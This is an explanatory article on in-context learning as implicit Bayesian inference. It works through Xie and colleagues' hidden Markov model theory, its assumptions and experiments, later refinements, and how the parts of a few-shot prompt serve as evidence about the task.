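# In-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference, and where changes to the prompt break that account

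## What is few-shot prompting, and what would make it Bayesian?

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. A user writes a few inputs with their answers, then adds one more input without an answer. The model continues the text, often with the right answer. This technique is usually called few-shot prompting. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made the ability famous with GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 175 billion weights. The ability was surprising because OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict text.

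One explanation treats the examples in the prompt as evidence. The model saw many kinds of document during training, and the examples indicate which kind this one is. The model's predictions then shift as Bayes' rule for updating probabilities says they should. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) worked this out mathematically in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. In their survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023) credit them with the first Bayesian reading. The survey also covers other explanations, for instance that the network carries out something like gradient descent (the step-by-step error correction of ordinary training) as it reads the prompt.

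### From next-token prediction to a class label

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. Pretraining uses a very large body of text (300 billion tokens for GPT-3) to adjust the model's weights so that the token that actually came next gets a high probability. To produce text, software picks a token from the model's output distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

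The prompt is the text the model starts from. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) divides a few-shot prompt into demonstrations, which are input-label pairs, and a query, the final input whose label the model must predict. In a sentiment prompt from *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), the first demonstration pairs "Subpar acting." with Negative and the second pairs "Beautiful film." with Positive. The query is "Amazing.", and the prompt ends with "Sentiment:".

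To classify the query, we compare the model's probabilities for "Positive" and "Negative" as the next token and choose the label with the higher one, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary. If "Positive" has probability 0.06 and "Negative" 0.02, these rescale to 0.75 and 0.25, and the answer is Positive. Some labels are several tokens long. For most tasks with such labels, Brown and colleagues compared the likelihood per token, so that a label would not score lower just because it was longer.

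The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the standard terms: zero-shot for a prompt with no demonstrations, one-shot for a prompt with one, and few-shot for a prompt with more. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as would fit in GPT-3's context window of 2,048 tokens. Fine-tuning, the older method, needs thousands of labelled examples for each task and, unlike prompting, changes the model's weights.

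Label probabilities are also biased independently of the query. When Zhao and colleagues replaced "Amazing." with the contentless string "N/A", GPT-3 still gave Positive a probability of 61.8 per cent, where an unbiased model would split evenly between Positive and Negative. They found that GPT-3 assigns higher probabilities to labels that are common in pretraining text, frequent in the prompt, or close to the prompt's end. To correct for this, they divide each label's probability by its probability under the contentless input and choose the label with the higher result. A query that scores 60 per cent Positive would then be labelled Negative, because 0.60/0.618 is less than 0.40/0.382. A label's probability therefore depends on how common the label word is as well as on the task, which matters once the labels change language.

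### Demonstrations in one language, the query in another

Cross-lingual in-context learning uses the same prompt format, but the demonstrations are in a source language, often English, and the query is in a target language. *Multilingual LLMs are Better Cross-lingual In-context Learners with Alignment* (Tanwar, Borthakur and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with Spanish as the target language. The demonstrations are "That movie was good.", labelled Positive, and "Depression is the new pandemic.", labelled Negative. The query is "Ella lo está haciendo bien" ("She is doing it well"), and the right answer is "positiva".

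In their set-up the source and target labels translate one for one, and the prediction is whichever target label has the highest probability after the query:

predicted label = the y in {positiva, negativa} with the largest p(y | demonstrations, query)

Neither Spanish label appears in this prompt. The demonstrations pair English sentences with English labels, so the model has to supply the Spanish labels itself unless the user adds a label aligner, which is a sentence that translates the labels.

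Cross-lingual prompting is most attractive for low-resource languages, which have little text in the model's training data. Labelled examples in these languages are also scarce. Tanwar and colleagues put the gap in annotated data between high- and low-resource languages at an order of magnitude. English demonstrations already exist, and anyone can reuse them. In *LLMs Are Few-Shot In-Context Low-Resource Language Learners*, Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and Fung (2024) add that training the largest models further on each new language takes a great deal of computing, and that fine-tuning often erases abilities the model had before. Prompting avoids both problems because it doesn't change the weights. They also concede that cross-lingual prompting still does worse than translating the query first, especially in low-resource languages. It is presumably most useful for languages that have no good translation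 system.

### Bayes' rule and the average over concepts

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating the probability of a hypothesis given evidence. The prior is the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the evidence, and it is proportional to the prior times the likelihood.

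For few-shot prompting the evidence is the prompt and the hypotheses are latent concepts. A latent concept is an unobserved variable that fixes a document's topic, its format and the relation between its inputs and outputs. The Stanford AI Lab's introduction to the theory offers "news topics" as an example: one concept that takes in the vocabulary of news, the way journalists write articles, and the link between an article and its topic. Bayes' rule then reads:

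p(concept | prompt) = p(prompt | concept) × p(concept) / p(prompt)

What the user sees, however, is a prediction and not a posterior. To get from one to the other, take the prediction that each concept would make and average, giving each concept its posterior as weight:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over all concepts (Xie and colleagues write an integral, which also covers concepts that vary continuously). Statisticians call the result the posterior predictive. It follows from the rules of probability alone, because the probability of an output is the sum of its probabilities under each concept, weighted by how probable that concept is given the prompt. When nearly all the posterior probability is on one concept, the average is almost the same as that concept's prediction, and the model behaves as if it had identified the task. While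 the posterior is still spread out, the prediction mixes those of several concepts.

Xie and colleagues use the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". Suppose there are only two concepts, with probabilities invented for illustration. The right concept, a list of people with their nationalities, has prior 0.1. The other, ordinary biographical prose, has prior 0.9, and in it "was" is more often followed by "a", as in "was a physicist". Names are equally likely under both, but the matching nationality has probability 0.4 in the list and 0.1 in prose. Each demonstration is therefore four times as likely under the right concept.

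The updating is easy with odds, because the new odds are the old odds times the ratio of the likelihoods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls this the odds ratio rule. The odds for the right concept start at 1 to 9, and each demonstration multiplies them by four. After one demonstration they are 4 to 9, or a probability of 4/13 (about 0.31). For the predictions, let "Polish" have probability 0.4 in the list and 0.1 in prose, and let "a" have probability 0.1 in the list and 0.5 in prose.

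| Demonstrations | Odds for the right concept | Its posterior | Probability of "Polish" | Probability of "a" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 4 to 9 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 16 to 9 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 64 to 9 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.15 |

After one demonstration "a" is still ahead, but the second puts "Polish" in front. The prior counts only once, while each demonstration multiplies the odds again, so even a strong prior is eventually outweighed if the demonstrations keep favouring the same concept. Weaker evidence takes longer to do this: if the factor were 1.5 instead of four, the right concept would need six demonstrations to pass a probability of one half. Multiplying the factors assumes that the demonstrations are independent given the concept.

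Real models do not always improve with each added demonstration. GPT-3's accuracy on the trivia test TriviaQA rose steadily, from 64.3 per cent with no demonstrations to 68.0 with one and 71.2 with many. But on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, it fell from 76.2 per cent with no demonstrations to 72.5 with one, then rose to 86.4 with many. Brown and colleagues suggested that models need several examples to recognise the fill-in-the-blank pattern, although their zero-shot prompt also had a different format. In classification tasks, Zhao and colleagues traced many such one-shot dips to GPT-3 repeating the label of the only demonstration. The two-concept example cannot produce either kind of dip, because every demonstration in it raises the probability of the right answer.

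Users cannot directly control a language model's prior, which comes from pretraining. They can only change the prompt. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) treats this as a defect because Bayesian learning needs both a prior and a likelihood, while ordinary in-context learning provides only the posterior predictive, with no way to adjust the prior or the likelihood separately.

### Measuring the gap between two distributions

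The factor of four in the example expresses how strongly one demonstration favours one concept over another. The general measure of how far one probability distribution P differs from another, Q, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each possible outcome, take the logarithm of P's probability divided by Q's, then average these logarithms using P's probabilities as weights:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x))

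The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose P gives Positive 0.9 and Negative 0.1, while Q gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Then KL(P‖Q) is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.31, so the order matters, unlike with an ordinary distance. Both distributions give Positive the higher probability, so a test that counts only correct labels would score them the same even though the divergence between them is not zero.

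In Bayesian updating, a demonstration that is four times as likely under the right concept as under a rival adds ln 4, about 1.39, to the logarithm of the odds favoring the right concept. If P is the distribution of demonstrations under the right concept and Q the distribution under the rival, the KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average change in the log odds per demonstration drawn from P, including the occasional demonstration that favors the rival. Xie and colleagues use KL divergence to state how clearly the demonstrations must distinguish the right concept from its rivals.

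### What "implicit" means

Implicit Bayesian inference is the claim that a language model makes predictions as if it had averaged over concepts. This does not require the model to store a table of concepts and their probabilities.

We would expect this if every training document were produced by first choosing a concept and then writing text that fits it. The best possible prediction of the next token, given the text so far, would then be the posterior predictive. Any model that predicts such documents perfectly must therefore output it, whatever happens inside the network. *TabMosaic* (2026), a paper on generating tables of data, says that such a model "marginalizes the latent task rather than inferring it explicitly", meaning that it averages over the possible tasks.

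*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) examines when a model trained without a latent variable predicts as though it had one. Roughly, it is sufficient that the model's forecasts do not drift on average as it conditions on its own successive predictions. Predicting as though there were a latent variable therefore has consequences that an experimenter can test and that a model could fail to show.

Good predictions alone do not reveal the mechanism. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models long strings of letters from hidden Markov models, random processes that move among unseen states and emit a symbol at each move. The main model they studied, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted about as well as a rule that looks back only three to five letters, and they point out that such a rule could match its accuracy without computing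 a posterior. However, simple linear read-outs of the models' internal activity closely recovered the correct posterior over the hidden states, with peak R² (the share of variation a read-out accounts for) between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers overwrote that part of the activity with an unrelated posterior, the predictions got much worse. This is evidence that the models represent and use a posterior, rather than only behaving as if they did. But the task was artificial, and the posterior was over the states of one process, not over the concepts behind different kinds of document.

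The argument from perfect prediction is also limited to text from the pretraining distribution, which the model learned to predict. Prompts come from a different distribution, the prompt distribution. A biography may well go from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation, but it will hardly ever jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", as a few-shot prompt does at the end of its first demonstration. So although Xie and colleagues assume that the model has fitted the pretraining distribution exactly, they still have to prove that it predicts correctly on text which that distribution almost never produces.

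## How can examples pick out a task the model already knows?

To show that a few-shot prompt reveals its task, Xie and colleagues weigh the evidence inside each demonstration against the noise from the unnatural joins between demonstrations. If the evidence outweighs the noise, the model's answer becomes the right one as the number of demonstrations grows. They use this argument in place of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the standard tool for showing that a posterior concentrates on the value that best fits the data. That theorem typically assumes independent observations from the same distribution as the model, and the demonstrations in a prompt satisfy neither condition.

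### One hidden Markov model per concept

In a hidden Markov model, each unseen state emits a token, and the next state depends only on the current one. A table called the transition matrix lists the probability of moving from each state to every other state.

In the theory, each concept has its own transition matrix. Each document is generated by drawing a concept from the prior, then running that concept's hidden Markov model from the first token to the last. For biographies, states that emit names might usually lead to states that emit nationalities. The pretraining distribution is the mixture of all these hidden Markov models. To predict the next token well, a model has to infer both the concept and the current hidden state.

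Prompts are generated the same way, with one change. All demonstrations in a prompt share a single concept, the prompt concept θ*. Each demonstration begins from a fresh starting state, drawn from a separate "prompt start" distribution, and the hidden Markov model of θ* then runs for k tokens. The first k − 1 tokens are the input and the last one is the label. A delimiter such as a line break separates each demonstration from the next. The query follows the n demonstrations and has k − 1 tokens, with no label.

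The text within a demonstration is therefore what θ* would produce in pretraining. Only the transitions between demonstrations are unusual, because each new demonstration starts from a freshly drawn hidden state instead of continuing from the previous one.

The model's answer is the label with the highest probability given the prompt, under the pretraining distribution. The right answer is the label with the highest probability given the query, under the prompt distribution. The theory has to show that these are the same label.

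### The five assumptions

The proof needs five assumptions, some of them about the delimiter and some about the concepts.

1. Some hidden states always emit the delimiter, and no other state ever does. A line break therefore reveals that the document is in one of these delimiter states, though not which one.
2. No delimiter is much more likely under one concept than under another. Under θ*, the probability of moving to a delimiter state is always above c1. Under every other concept it is always below c2. The probability that a document begins in a given delimiter state lies between c3 and c4.
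3. Demonstrations begin roughly as text under θ* normally continues after a delimiter. The total variation distance between the two distributions of starting states (the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event) is less than a quarter of the margin between the best label and the runner-up.
4. The prompt concept θ* is one of the concepts in the pretraining distribution.
5. Nothing in the prompt is impossible under θ*. Every move between hidden states has a probability above c5, every state starts a document with a probability of at least c8, and for every token there is a state that emits it with a probability above c6. The prior also covers every concept.

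The second assumption excludes delimiters that could be mistaken for part of an input. The third is stricter when the top two labels have similar probabilities. If the best label has probability 0.6 and the runner-up 0.4, the margin is 0.2 and the two starting distributions must differ by less than 0.05.

The fourth assumption matters most for interpreting the theory, because it implies that demonstrations can only indicate which known task to do and never teach the model a new one. The set-up also covers only prompts made up of demonstrations, delimiters and the query, so it does not apply to prompts with an added instruction.

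### Why the wrong concepts drop out

The derivation starts from the posterior predictive. Replace each posterior by Bayes' rule, then divide everything by p(prompt | θ*):

p(label | prompt) ∝ Σ p(label | prompt, θ) × p(θ) × p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*)

The sum runs over all concepts θ. The division is harmless because p(prompt | θ*) is the same number for every label and every concept. It turns the last factor into a likelihood ratio, which measures how well a rival θ accounts for the prompt compared with θ*. The average logarithm of this ratio per demonstration is

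r_n(θ) = (1/n) × ln( p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*) )

so the ratio itself equals exp(n × r_n(θ)). For θ* it is always 1. For a rival whose r_n settles at a negative number, say −0.3, it is about 0.05 after 10 demonstrations and about 0.0000003 after 50. The rival's term disappears from the sum, and only the prediction of θ* is left. In the two-concept example about Marie Curie, r_n was −ln 4 from the start.

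That example assumed that the demonstrations were independent given the concept. In a hidden Markov model they are not. The state at the end of one demonstration affects which delimiter state comes next, and the delimiter state affects the demonstration after it. Xie and colleagues use the second assumption to limit this dependence. At each join, the step into the delimiter can favour a rival over θ* by a factor of at most c2/c1. The step out of the delimiter, to the start of the next demonstration, can favour the rival by at most (c2/c1) × (c4/c3). Apart from these factors, the proof can treat the demonstrations as independent. Taking logarithms gives the delimiter error:

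ε_delim = 2 × ln(c2/c1) + ln(c4/c3)

With independent demonstrations, the average log-likelihood ratio approaches its expected value as n grows. This expected value is a difference of two KL divergences: that of the prompt distribution from θ*, minus that of the prompt distribution from the rival. The divergence from θ* would be zero if demonstrations began in the same way as documents do. They don't, but since every state starts a document with a probability of at least c8, it cannot exceed the start error:

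ε_start = ln(1/c8)

The divergence from the rival is the useful evidence, and it splits into one term per token. Let KL_j be the average divergence between the true distribution of a demonstration's j-th token and the rival's prediction for it, given the earlier tokens of that demonstration. Then

limit of r_n(θ) < −(KL_1 + KL_2 + … + KL_k) + ε_start + ε_delim

The right-hand side is negative when the evidence exceeds the errors. This is the distinguishability condition, which has to hold for every rival θ:

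KL_1 + KL_2 + … + KL_k > ε_start + ε_delim

Each demonstration adds both evidence and errors. If the errors are larger than the evidence, adding more demonstrations does not satisfy the condition, because each one also adds a join. Longer demonstrations do help, because the extra tokens add evidence without adding joins.

### How long a demonstration has to be

As an example with invented constants, let c1 = 0.1, c2 = 0.2, c3 = 0.05, c4 = 0.1 and c8 = 0.01. The delimiter error is 2 × ln 2 + ln 2, or about 2.1, and the start error is ln 100, or about 4.6. The total is about 6.7 nats. A nat is the unit of evidence when logarithms are natural, and one nat multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72.

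In terms of odds rather than logarithms, each join could favour a rival by a factor of up to 2 × 2 × 2 × 100 = 800. If every token supplies one nat of evidence against the rival, six tokens multiply the odds against it by about 403, which is too little, and seven multiply them by about 1,097. So a demonstration needs at least seven tokens, or 14 if each token supplies only half a nat.

A demonstration just over the threshold does little to rule out a rival. A seven-token demonstration has a surplus of about 0.3 nats, so ten of them are needed to reduce a rival's likelihood ratio to roughly 0.04 on average. A single ten-token demonstration, with a surplus of 3.3 nats, has about the same effect. The threshold is also conservative because the proof assumes the worst case at every join, so a six-token demonstration may well work in practice, although the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

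Most of the error in this example comes from the start term, which grows with the number of hidden states. The starting probabilities sum to 1 and none is below c8, so a model with 100 states cannot have a c8 above 0.01. A realistic language would have far more states, so the start term would be larger and demonstrations would need to be longer or more distinctive.

Only one of the seven tokens is the label. The other six belong to the input and count as evidence in the same way, which is one reason demonstrations with random labels might still be useful.

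### What the three theorems prove

Under the five assumptions and the distinguishability condition, the model's answer converges to the right answer as n goes to infinity, and its error rate approaches the lowest that any predictor could achieve (Theorem 1). That rate may be above zero, since some queries are ambiguous even to a reader who knows the concept.

This result requires more than ruling out the wrong concepts. Even with θ* identified, the model's predictions assume that the query begins as text usually does after a delimiter, when its start is actually drawn from the prompt start distribution. The third assumption ensures that this mismatch changes each label's probability by less than half the margin, so the best label still has the highest probability. The probabilities can still be wrong, however many demonstrations there are. That matters for cross-lingual prompts, because the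 label-matching assumption concerns whole distributions and not just the top label.

Theorems 2 and 3 cover prompts that fail the distinguishability condition. For example, if concepts vary continuously, some are always too close to θ* for demonstrations of a fixed length to tell them apart. But concepts that are hard to distinguish from θ* also make similar predictions, so confusing them with θ* causes limited error. If the evidence distinguishing a concept from θ* over k tokens is at most ε_start + ε_delim, the average difference per token must shrink as k grows.

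Theorem 2 uses this to bound the additional error, assuming that predictions change smoothly with the concept. The bound is looser if the predictions are much more sensitive to some changes in the concept than to others. Theorem 3 drops the smoothness assumption and instead lets the query's length vary at random between 2 and k tokens. The demonstrations all still have length k, and Xie and colleagues leave this mismatch to future work.

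They describe the additional error as falling roughly in proportion to 1/k, but for long demonstrations the limit on it falls more like 1/√k, because the function that converts divergence into error behaves like a square root near zero. The limits are also loose. With the 6.7 nats of the worked example, the formula in the proof of Theorem 3 allows up to 77 percentage points of additional error for 21-token demonstrations, and up to 36 points for 101 tokens. The two theorems are good evidence that longer demonstrations help, but they do not predict how accurate a model will be.

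### Small models trained on artificial text

Nobody knows which concepts are in GPT-3's training data, so Xie and colleagues made a dataset, GINC (Generative IN-Context learning), in which they controlled the concepts. Each hidden state combines one of 10 entities, such as Einstein, with one of 10 properties, such as nationality. A fixed table gives the token for each of the 100 combinations. The entity stays the same from one token to the next with a probability of at least 0.9, while the property changes according to the concept's transition matrix. A concept is thus a pattern for the order in which properties appear.

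The training data had 5 concepts, all equally likely, and 1,000 documents totalling about 10 million tokens. The prompts had 0 to 64 demonstrations of 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens, with 2,500 prompts for each combination. The researchers defined the right label as the most probable one, so a perfect predictor would score 100 per cent. They trained Transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, with 4, 12 and 16 layers. They also trained an LSTM, an older type that reads one token at a time and carries a memory forward.

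Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations and with their length, as the theory predicts. The table gives accuracy in per cent with 64 demonstrations of 10 tokens each, averaged over five training runs.

| Model | 50-token vocabulary | 100-token vocabulary | 150-token vocabulary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer, 4 layers | 60.2 | 67.4 | 92.8 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 81.2 | 84.6 | 98.4 |
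| Transformer, 16 layers | 84.7 | 88.7 | 98.1 |
| LSTM | 95.8 | 95.8 | 99.2 |

A larger vocabulary makes the task easier even though there are more possible answers. With only 50 tokens, many hidden states share a token, so the current state is harder to infer from the text.

The differences between networks are harder to reconcile with the theory, in which only the pretraining distribution matters. At a vocabulary of 50, the 12- and 16-layer Transformers had the same loss on new pretraining text (1.33), but the 16-layer one was 3.5 points more accurate on prompts. This gap is weak evidence because the 95 per cent intervals (±7.1 and ±3.4 points) overlap. The LSTM gives stronger evidence that two networks can fit the pretraining text about equally well and still differ a lot on prompts. Its loss of 1.35 was slightly worse than the 12-layer Transformer's, but it was 14.6 points more accurate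 on prompts. Xie and colleagues suggest that an LSTM may do well here because it resembles a hidden Markov model.

Further experiments with the 4-layer Transformer tested how in-context learning depends on the training data. When all the training documents came from one concept, additional demonstrations no longer improved accuracy. During training, this model never had to infer which concept a document came from. In-context learning also failed when the transitions between tokens in the training text were random, even though the model saw every possible transition. Variety alone is therefore not enough, and each document needs a consistent concept that the model can infer.

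A third test used prompts from five concepts that were not in the training data, and in-context learning failed here too. This agrees with the fourth assumption, but it does not show that every model must fail on a new task, since five concepts may be too few for a network to learn anything more general.

Accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points depending on the order of the same four demonstrations. The researchers drew 10 such sets and tried all 24 orders of each. If demonstrations were independent given the concept, their likelihoods would multiply and the order would make no difference. In a hidden Markov model, some dependence remains across the delimiter, so even an exact Bayesian predictor could be somewhat sensitive to order. The experiment does not separate that effect from the network's errors, and it used the least accurate of the four models.

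In some settings the models did better with no demonstrations than with a few. This happened with 12 concepts, a vocabulary of 100 and a temperature of 0.01 instead of 0.1, which made transitions between properties far more predictable. Accuracy could recover as the prompt grew. GPT-3 showed a similar pattern on LAMBADA, a test of guessing a passage's last word, where its accuracy dipped with one demonstration. Xie and colleagues think the unfamiliar format initially interferes with the model's predictions. This is plausible because a sudden jump between demonstrations is more surprising when text is highly predictable, but they did not test the explanation separately.

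They tested the effect of length on GPT-3 itself, again with LAMBADA. All test passages had 200 to 300 characters. Accuracy was 69.8 per cent with five demonstrations of the same length, and 70.7 per cent with five of 500 to 600 characters, even though the longer ones resembled the test passages less. Repeating the five short demonstrations gave 69.6 per cent, so lengthening the prompt without new content did not help. Ten different short demonstrations gave 71.4 per cent. The theory predicts this order, but the differences are too small to add much support.

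### From infinitely many demonstrations to a few

Theorem 1 applies in the limit of infinitely many demonstrations, but users typically supply a handful. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) analyze finite numbers of demonstrations using the "probably approximately correct" framework from learning theory. This framework concerns how many examples are enough to keep the error and the chance of failure within chosen tolerances. They prove that for in-context learning, this number grows only polynomially as the tolerances shrink.

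The result also extends well beyond hidden Markov models. It holds for any mixture of concepts in which text before and after a line break is nearly independent under each concept, every token always has some minimum probability, and every concept has some minimum prior. The model only has to approximate each next-token probability of the pretraining distribution. Under these conditions, the likelihood of a wrong concept relative to the right one falls exponentially with the number of demonstrations, even with randomly flipped labels.

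The more general result of Wies and colleagues depends on demanding numerical conditions. In their lemma about wrong concepts, the divergence between the right concept and each rival must be more than 8 × ln(1/(a × b)), where a measures how independent the text is across a line break (1 is perfect) and b is the minimum probability of a token. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, b cannot exceed 1/50, so even with perfect independence the divergence must be more than 31 nats, compared with 6.7 in the worked example above. The best label must also lead by at least 4 × (1 − a²), which is already 0.39 for a = 0.95. They call their assumptions mild, which is fair as a description of the kinds of text they allow, but not of these numerical conditions.

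Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning* that the original theory relies on contrived assumptions and fails to explain why such short prompts work. They divide a model's prediction error into three parts, due to irreducible randomness, imperfect knowledge of the whole training distribution, and not knowing which concept produced the current text. With a very large training set, the second part becomes negligible. The third is at most ln(N)/τ per token, where N is the number of concepts and τ is the number of tokens in the context.

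The logarithm explains how a short text can be enough. Identifying one concept among a million takes at most ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats, and over 1,000 tokens this comes to 0.014 nats per token. A simple inequality leads to the same figure when all N concepts are equally likely:

p(prompt) ≥ p(θ*) × p(prompt | θ*)

The average includes the right concept, θ*, with prior weight p(θ*). The averaged prediction's total log loss is therefore at most ln(1/p(θ*)) nats higher than that of a predictor that knew θ* from the start.

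However, this bound does not solve the problem of unnatural prompts, because Jeon and colleagues assume that the text in the context comes from the same process as the training documents. They also bound the total error over all tokens, while the user of a few-shot prompt cares only about the last one. A rival concept might predict the odd jumps between demonstrations better than θ* does, and so gain enough posterior probability to make the predicted label wrong. The distinguishability condition is meant to rule this out.

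### Choosing demonstrations by their posterior

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models*, doubted that results about hidden Markov models carry over to natural language and wanted a theory they could test on real models. They replaced the hidden Markov model with a simple causal diagram of three variables: the input, the label and a continuous concept. In some tasks the input and the concept determine the label, while in others the label comes first, as when a reviewer forms an opinion and then writes the review.

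They prove that few-shot prompting can never beat a classifier that knows the right concept. They also state that the two are equally good only if the posterior is entirely on that concept, which is too strong. In the Marie Curie example, "Polish" was already the top answer when the right concept had a posterior of 0.64, and accuracy depends only on the top answer. Their practical advice from the theorem, to choose demonstrations that give the right concept a high posterior, still makes sense.

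To apply it, they need a stand-in for the concept, so they add ten new tokens to the vocabulary of GPT-2 Large, a small model by current standards. They train only the vectors that represent these tokens, until the tokens help the model do the task. For each of 100 candidate demonstrations, they then measure the probability the model assigns to the new tokens after it, and they use the four highest-scoring candidates as the prompt.

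Across eight GPT models and eight classification datasets, the chosen demonstrations improved accuracy by an average of 12.5 per cent compared with random ones. On a sample of 200 mathematical word problems, demonstrations chosen with the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 raised that model's accuracy from 11.4 to 19.3 per cent, and ChatGPT's from 76.5 to 81.2 per cent. The advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the trained tokens with random existing ones, so the trained tokens must carry some information about the task.

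This is the most practical support for the theory so far, because a quantity it identifies helps to pick better prompts for real models. The support isn't conclusive, since a demonstration that makes the trained tokens probable could help for reasons unrelated to a posterior over concepts. For film reviews, the method tended to choose longer and more complex examples. The Bayesian account would predict this because longer demonstrations carry more evidence, but other explanations of in-context learning might predict it too.

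### Errors made by the network

The original theory treats the model as a perfect copy of the pretraining distribution. The LSTM's advantage on GINC suggests that this assumption leaves out something important. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) therefore splits the error into a Bayes gap and a posterior variance. The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the network's prediction and the ideal Bayesian one. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that even the ideal predictor has after reading the demonstrations. Better training can reduce only the Bayes gap, while more demonstrations reduce the posterior variance.

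They study regression, where the label is a number, and prove that the Bayes gap of a simplified Transformer that gives every demonstration equal weight shrinks as the number and length of training prompts increase together. They also trained a GPT-2-type network on a mixture of linear and non-linear problems. A formula using both the number and length of training prompts accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in the gap, while either one alone accounted for 3 per cent or less.

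Their result for the ideal predictor resembles that of Xie and colleagues. The error from not knowing the type of task falls exponentially with the number of examples, if each one favours the true type on average. The remaining error comes from the difficulty of the task itself, such as estimating the slope of a line from noisy points. After only a few examples, the trained network in the experiment came close to a predictor that knew the type in advance.

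Wakayama and Suzuki also examine what happens when the inputs in a prompt differ from those in training. The change in the Bayes gap is at most proportional to the distance between the two distributions of prompts, provided the tasks and the noise stay the same. A more important limitation is that their network was trained on prompts made of demonstrations, so few-shot prompts were familiar to it. Wies and colleagues had already criticised earlier studies of this kind for not explaining how a model trained on ordinary text copes with prompts that look nothing like it. Wakayama and Suzuki drop the original theory's assumption of a perfect model, but unlike that theory, their analysis doesn't cover prompts that are unnatural for the model.

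### Concepts that were not in the training data

The fourth assumption remains the hardest to relax. Wies and colleagues list tasks outside the pretraining distribution and the role of model size as open questions. The failure on new concepts in GINC suggests that the assumption is necessary, but large models do not always fail on such tasks. The Stanford AI Lab's introduction to the theory mentions an artificial task that labels sports as animals and vegetables as sports. GPT-3 learned it almost perfectly from demonstrations, although such a task is unlikely to have appeared in its training text.

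One possible answer is that a concept is a combination of several variables. A model might learn the categories from some documents and how to swap labels from others, then combine them for the first time in a prompt. Xie and colleagues propose something similar for syntax and meaning. Neither proposal comes with a proof, and both make the theory harder to test, since almost any success on a new task could count as a new combination of old parts.

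Which tasks the examples can pick out also depends on the model's prior. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) compares trained models with two ideal Bayesian predictors. The "memorizing" predictor has a prior over only the tasks in the training data, while the "generalizing" predictor has a prior over the wider distribution those tasks came from. A model that behaves like the memorizing predictor cannot identify a new task, but one that behaves like the generalizing predictor can if the task comes from the same wider distribution. Both predictors are Bayesian, so neither success nor failure on new tasks would by itself refute the Bayesian account.

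The wider distribution has limits too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, describes in-context learning as amortized inference, in which the network learns an inference rule during pretraining and reuses it for each prompt. The rule depends on the mixture of tasks the network was trained on. A network trained on two families of tasks does not automatically handle tasks between them, because it may have seen too few examples there to learn which procedure applies.

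## Which parts of the prompt count as evidence?

Any part of a prompt is evidence if some concepts make it more probable than others do. In the Stanford AI Lab's introduction to the theory, Xie and Min distinguish four sources of evidence in a few-shot prompt:

- the inputs, such as film reviews
- the output set, meaning the labels in use, such as Positive and Negative
- the format, meaning the layout and any fixed words such as "Sentiment:"
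- the pairing of each input with its label

The likelihood of a demonstration splits into one factor for each source. If S is the output set, then

p(demonstration | θ) = p(input | θ) × p(format | input, θ) × p(label in S | input, format, θ) × p(label | label in S, input, format, θ)

The last factor, the pairing, is the probability of this label for this input, given that the label comes from S. Dividing each factor by its value under a rival concept gives the number by which that source of evidence multiplies the odds.

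In this example, the demonstration "Beautiful film." is labelled Positive, and the probabilities are invented. The right concept is the sentiment of film reviews, and two rivals are sentiment with the labels swapped and sorting news by topic. If only the two sentiment labels are considered, Positive has a probability of 0.9 under the right concept and 0.1 under the swapped one. Its probability is 0.5 under the news concept, which doesn't link these labels to the inputs.

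| Source of evidence | Odds factor against news topics | Odds factor against swapped sentiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | 5 | 1 |
| Format | 2 | 1 |
| Output set | 10 | 1 |
| Pairing | 1.8 | 9 |
| All four | 180 | 9 |

If the demonstration has the wrong label, the pairing factor against news topics drops to 0.2, but the product is still 20, so even a mislabelled review is good evidence that the task is sentiment. A wrong label also divides the odds of the usual meaning over the swapped one by nine, so equal numbers of right and wrong labels cancel out and leave the prior odds unchanged. Since text with swapped labels is rare, those prior odds should strongly favour the usual meaning, and random labels should do little harm to a model that already knows the task.

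### Taking the evidence away piece by piece

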